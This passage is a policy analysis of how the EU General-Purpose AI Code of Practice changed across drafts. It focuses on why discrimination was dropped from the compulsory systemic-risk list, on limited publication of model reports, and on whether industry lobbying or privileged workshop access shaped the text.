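The Model Reports would be the most useful evidence, but Signatories send them to the AI Office and do not have to publish them in full. The AI Office normally receives them unredacted and must protect confidential information. Any summary a Signatory has to publish must include high-level descriptions of the assessment results and safeguards, but it does not have to list the risks the Signatory rejected.

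The public therefore cannot tell from these rules whether any Signatory has identified discrimination or sexual abuse material as systemic, or how companies interpret "specific to". If a summary does not mention discrimination, the company may have studied the risk thoroughly before rejecting it, or may have barely considered it. The first two drafts would have made this easier to check, because they required Signatories to publish their frameworks and model reports with redactions. In the third draft, the Chairs limited publication to cases where it was necessary to assess or reduce risk, explaining that this followed the Act more closely. The final text requires a more thorough search for risks than the first draft did, but gives outsiders less opportunity to check that search.

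Some clues may still become public. Signatories must publish the criteria they use to select outside evaluators, so a company that asked for specialists in employment discrimination would probably have identified that risk. Evaluators may also publish their findings, and a Signatory generally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. But these clues are more likely to reveal the risks a company has accepted as systemic than those it has rejected.

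The AI Office is in a better position to check, and it began sending providers formal requests for information in August 2026. It can ask the company in the example why it left out discrimination and compare the answer with those of other providers. A request for information does not mean that the AI Office has found a breach, and it does not settle which reading of "specific to" is correct. Much of the exchange may stay confidential. If the AI Office persuaded the company to add discrimination to its assessment, the public might learn of it only from the company's next summary, which the company might not have to publish.

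## How far can the changes be traced to the submissions?

The Chairs credited feedback for several small changes to the risk identification rules, but not for any of the four most important ones. Two of those four, both in the final text, closely match demands that civil-society groups and the Act's negotiators had made publicly a few months earlier. Another, removing discrimination from the compulsory list, matches a request from large companies, although the Chairs may have raised the idea first. The fourth, publishing criteria in the second draft, has no clear source other than the Chairs' own questions.

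The best available evidence that submissions led to a change is a note in which the Chairs, who had seen the responses, explain that they changed a clause because respondents asked. A match with an earlier public demand is weaker evidence, because the Chairs could have reached the same view without it. If a change has neither kind of evidence, outsiders can't tell where it came from.

### Changes the Chairs credited to feedback

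In the notes to the *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Chairs credited respondents with the clearer process for identifying risks, the return of the name "loss of control" and the decision to make risk tiers optional outside the compulsory list. They also narrowed the forecasts providers had to make, after respondents said that capabilities are easier to predict than outcomes such as economic damage. All these changes made the rules clearer or easier to apply.

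In their note on the shorter compulsory list, the Chairs wrote that some risks "were found to be better addressed" by other laws, but did not say who had found this. They were more specific about other changes. They named small companies and civil-society organisations as supporters of a reference to the EU whistleblowing directive, and explained that they had extended the time for keeping records of serious incidents from 12 months to 36 because respondents thought 12 too short. Perhaps feedback mattered less for the list of risks, or perhaps the Chairs preferred to give a legal reason for a controversial decision.

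The European Commission said that the improvements in the third draft were based on feedback, but this statement covers the whole draft, so it does little to trace any single change to the submissions. The final text has no notes on changes. In a statement reproduced on the Future of Life Institute's page, the Chairs wrote that the safety chapter incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts, and that it had required "difficult trade-offs", which they did not name.

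### The unpublished survey responses

The Commission promised to keep answers to the first survey confidential, and there is no known public collection of responses to the later ones. Most of the public submissions come from civil-society groups and associations that chose to publish them. Some company papers are available only because they appear in the German lobbying register or campaigners obtained copies. Those papers went to governments, and the companies may have told the Chairs something different.

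It is therefore impossible to count how many respondents wanted discrimination removed from the list. When the Chairs wrote that "stakeholders asked" for something, they could have meant three companies or 200 organisations. A change that nobody demanded publicly may still have been requested in the hundreds of unpublished responses.

The Commission could have released some of this information without naming anyone. The form in COMMUNIA's *First Draft General Purpose AI Code of Practice Survey* (2024) asked respondents to choose a category, such as model provider or rightsholder organisation. A breakdown by category would have shown whether providers disagreed with the other respondents about the list, but the Chairs gave only totals in their opening statements.

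### How strong is the evidence for each change?

| Change | Did the Chairs credit feedback? | Earlier public demand | Evidence that submissions caused it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria for choosing risks, second draft | No | No close match | Weak |
| Discrimination off the compulsory list, third draft | No, they gave legal reasons | Model providers' position paper | Moderate |
| Set process for compiling risks, final text | No notes on changes | Civil-society letter, March 2025 | Moderate |
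| Examples that Signatories "will draw upon", final text | No notes on changes | Civil-society and negotiators' letters, March 2025 | Fairly strong |

#### The criteria

The Chairs asked respondents for criteria in November 2024, so they were probably planning to publish some regardless of the answers. The ten considerations do not include two proposals from the public submissions, CDT Europe's weighing of likelihood against severity and the trade association ACT's test of intended use. The consideration about whether providers can assess a risk resembles Hugging Face's doubts about what developers can measure, but Hugging Face published those doubts two weeks after the survey closed and only a week before the second draft. It may have made the same point earlier in a survey response, which would be stronger evidence of influence.

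#### Discrimination

Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl concluded that "the tech giants got their way" on discrimination. They had seen lobby papers in which Google and Microsoft asked, in identical wording, for assessment of this risk to become optional. The change matches the request exactly, but there are several reasons to doubt that the request was decisive.

The position paper that Google filed in Germany represents the views of a group of model providers, so the identical wording may come from a shared text. That would still be coordination, as the two campaign groups alleged, but the papers would then be one demand instead of two independent ones. If the Chairs had suggested the removal themselves, as the position paper says, the companies did not have to introduce the idea, though their support may have decided the outcome.

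The Chairs also accepted only part of the companies' reasoning. They focused the list on risks specific to high-impact capabilities. But in the same draft they deleted the consideration about whether a provider can assess a risk, which would have supported the companies' argument about measurement.

A request from a large company was not enough by itself to change the text. In *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, Microsoft later made nearly the same arguments against listing harmful manipulation as a risk, but the Chairs kept it on the list. Microsoft also wanted outside assessment to be optional and asked the Chairs to remove duties to track near misses. The final text requires outside evaluation in most cases, and providers must consider near misses when they list possible risks. Microsoft did better on the separate adequacy assessment for each model, which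 the Chairs replaced with a regular assessment of a company's whole framework.

#### The process and the examples

*Civil society's urgent warning* complained that providers could select risks instead of investigating them, and that the third draft no longer indicated where an investigation of fundamental rights should start. The process for compiling risks addresses both complaints. Providers now start from five types of risk, one of which is risks to fundamental rights.

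The signatories had asked the Chairs to put fundamental rights and sexual abuse material in "the list of types of systemic risk". The Chairs put fundamental rights in a list of types and sexual abuse material among the examples, and left both off the compulsory list. If they were responding to the letter, they only partly met its request. They might also have introduced a structured search for risks without the letter, since they had said in the second draft that they wanted to follow existing risk management standards, which normally include one.

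The evidence is better for the wording of the examples. The civil-society groups had objected to the phrase "potential considerations", the Act's negotiators had also objected to the appendix, and by July the heading that prompted both complaints was gone. Benifei later said that the negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights, which fits the timing and direction of the change, although he had an interest in claiming success. His statement also credits pressure from politicians, which is different from the influence of a survey response.

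### Did companies have better access to the drafters?

According to Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, 15 US companies made up nearly half of those invited to the providers' workshops with the Chairs. About 350 other organisations could attend working group meetings and plenaries. They had to submit questions beforehand on a platform where participants voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during the meetings. Sources also said the organisers promised to circulate the minutes of the provider workshops but never did.

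Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier denied "structural favouring" and said everyone could take part "through the same channels", as Kroet reported in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* (2025). That is hard to accept, because the Chairs listed provider workshops as a separate part of the process, and civil society got its own workshop only after the third draft. The Commission also argued that the Code is mainly addressed to providers. This is a better argument, since drafters need to ask the people who will run a test whether it is feasible, but it does not explain why other participants could not read the minutes.

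Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain said the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not oblige the Commission to include civil society at all. Google complained to the Commission in January 2025 that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers. Google was right about the number of organisations, but that number matters less if most of them cannot speak.

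Companies could make requests in workshops without leaving a public record, while civil-society groups had more reason to publish their demands. Comparing the drafts with public demands therefore probably understates what companies obtained, although their better access does not prove influence.

There was also a dispute about who handled the written comments. The Commission had hired the consultancies Wavestone and Intellera and the think tank CEPS to support the drafting. Sources told the campaign groups that these contractors reviewed or summarised submissions for the drafters. All three had ties to model providers. Wavestone, for example, won a Microsoft partner award in late 2024. In June 2025, the campaign groups took their conflict-of-interest complaint to the European Ombudsman, according to Kroet's *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (2025). Christoph Demmke, a professor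 of public management, told them that such ties do not automatically create a conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that anyone slanted the summaries, but outsiders cannot compare them with the original submissions.

Several later accounts also describe a process that favoured industry, but they are not fully independent. Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies privileged access as the process neared its end. Gardhouse and colleagues concluded in 2026 that industry participation had shaped the Code "to a significant extent", but Oueslati co-wrote that paper too, and it cites the earlier article. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) calls the procedure flawed and draws on the campaign groups' investigation, for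 which the Writers' Council's own officials were sources.

EU officials rejected claims that industry pressure had weakened the final text, according to the newspaper Dawn. Several industry lobby groups still had "serious concerns" after the third draft, as Kroet reported in *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code* (2025), which suggests they had not got everything they wanted. But lobby groups have good reason to keep complaining while another draft is still to come.

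### What else could explain the changes?

The Chairs gave mainly legal reasons for the shorter list, and CDT also attributed the change to a narrow reading of the Act. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists legal advice from the AI Office among the main features of the drafting process, but that advice is not public. The AI Office may well have advised the Chairs on the definition of systemic risk, since it wanted one interpretation for all providers.

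In their July statement, the Chairs called specificity to the most advanced capabilities "the core component" of that definition. They asked the Commission to confirm this reading, perhaps because they knew from internal discussions that it agreed, or perhaps only because they hoped it would. The definition was the same in December, when assessing the risk of discrimination was still compulsory. The Chairs' view of the definition had changed by March, and the reason may have been legal advice, the companies' arguments or more time to think.

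Member states may also have influenced the changes. The Chairs met representatives of governments and of the European Parliament during the drafting, but did not record in the drafts what the representatives asked for. Google and Microsoft sent their papers to member states, so a company's request could have reached the Chairs through a government.

Pressure from the United States is a weaker explanation for the changes to the lists. Vice-President JD Vance warned in Paris in February 2025 that European regulation could "kill" AI. The US Mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter against the Code, which became public only in late April, six weeks after the third draft. The Mission reportedly complained that the Code was too burdensome in general. The next version made the search for other risks more demanding, which is the opposite of what the Mission would have wanted.

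The Commission's need for signatures probably mattered more. Meta's top lobbyist had said that the company would not sign without significant changes, and Google had cast doubt on its own participation. A voluntary code would have been of little use if the largest developers refused to sign it. The civil-society groups feared that the Chairs were under "huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". Such pressure could have led the Chairs to shorten the list of risks even if no submission had persuaded them. But they kept manipulation on the list despite Microsoft's objection, and Microsoft still signed.

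The Chairs also had their own views. According to the talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Matthias Samwald had worked on evaluating AI models, Alexander Zacherl had joined the UK's AI safety institute very early, and Nitarshan Rajkumar had co-founded it. People with this background would probably see cyberattacks, CBRN weapons and loss of control as obvious risks to include, which may be why those risks stayed on the list despite Hugging Face's objections to two of them. Their expertise does not explain well why discrimination was removed, because the same people had made it a compulsory risk in the first two drafts.
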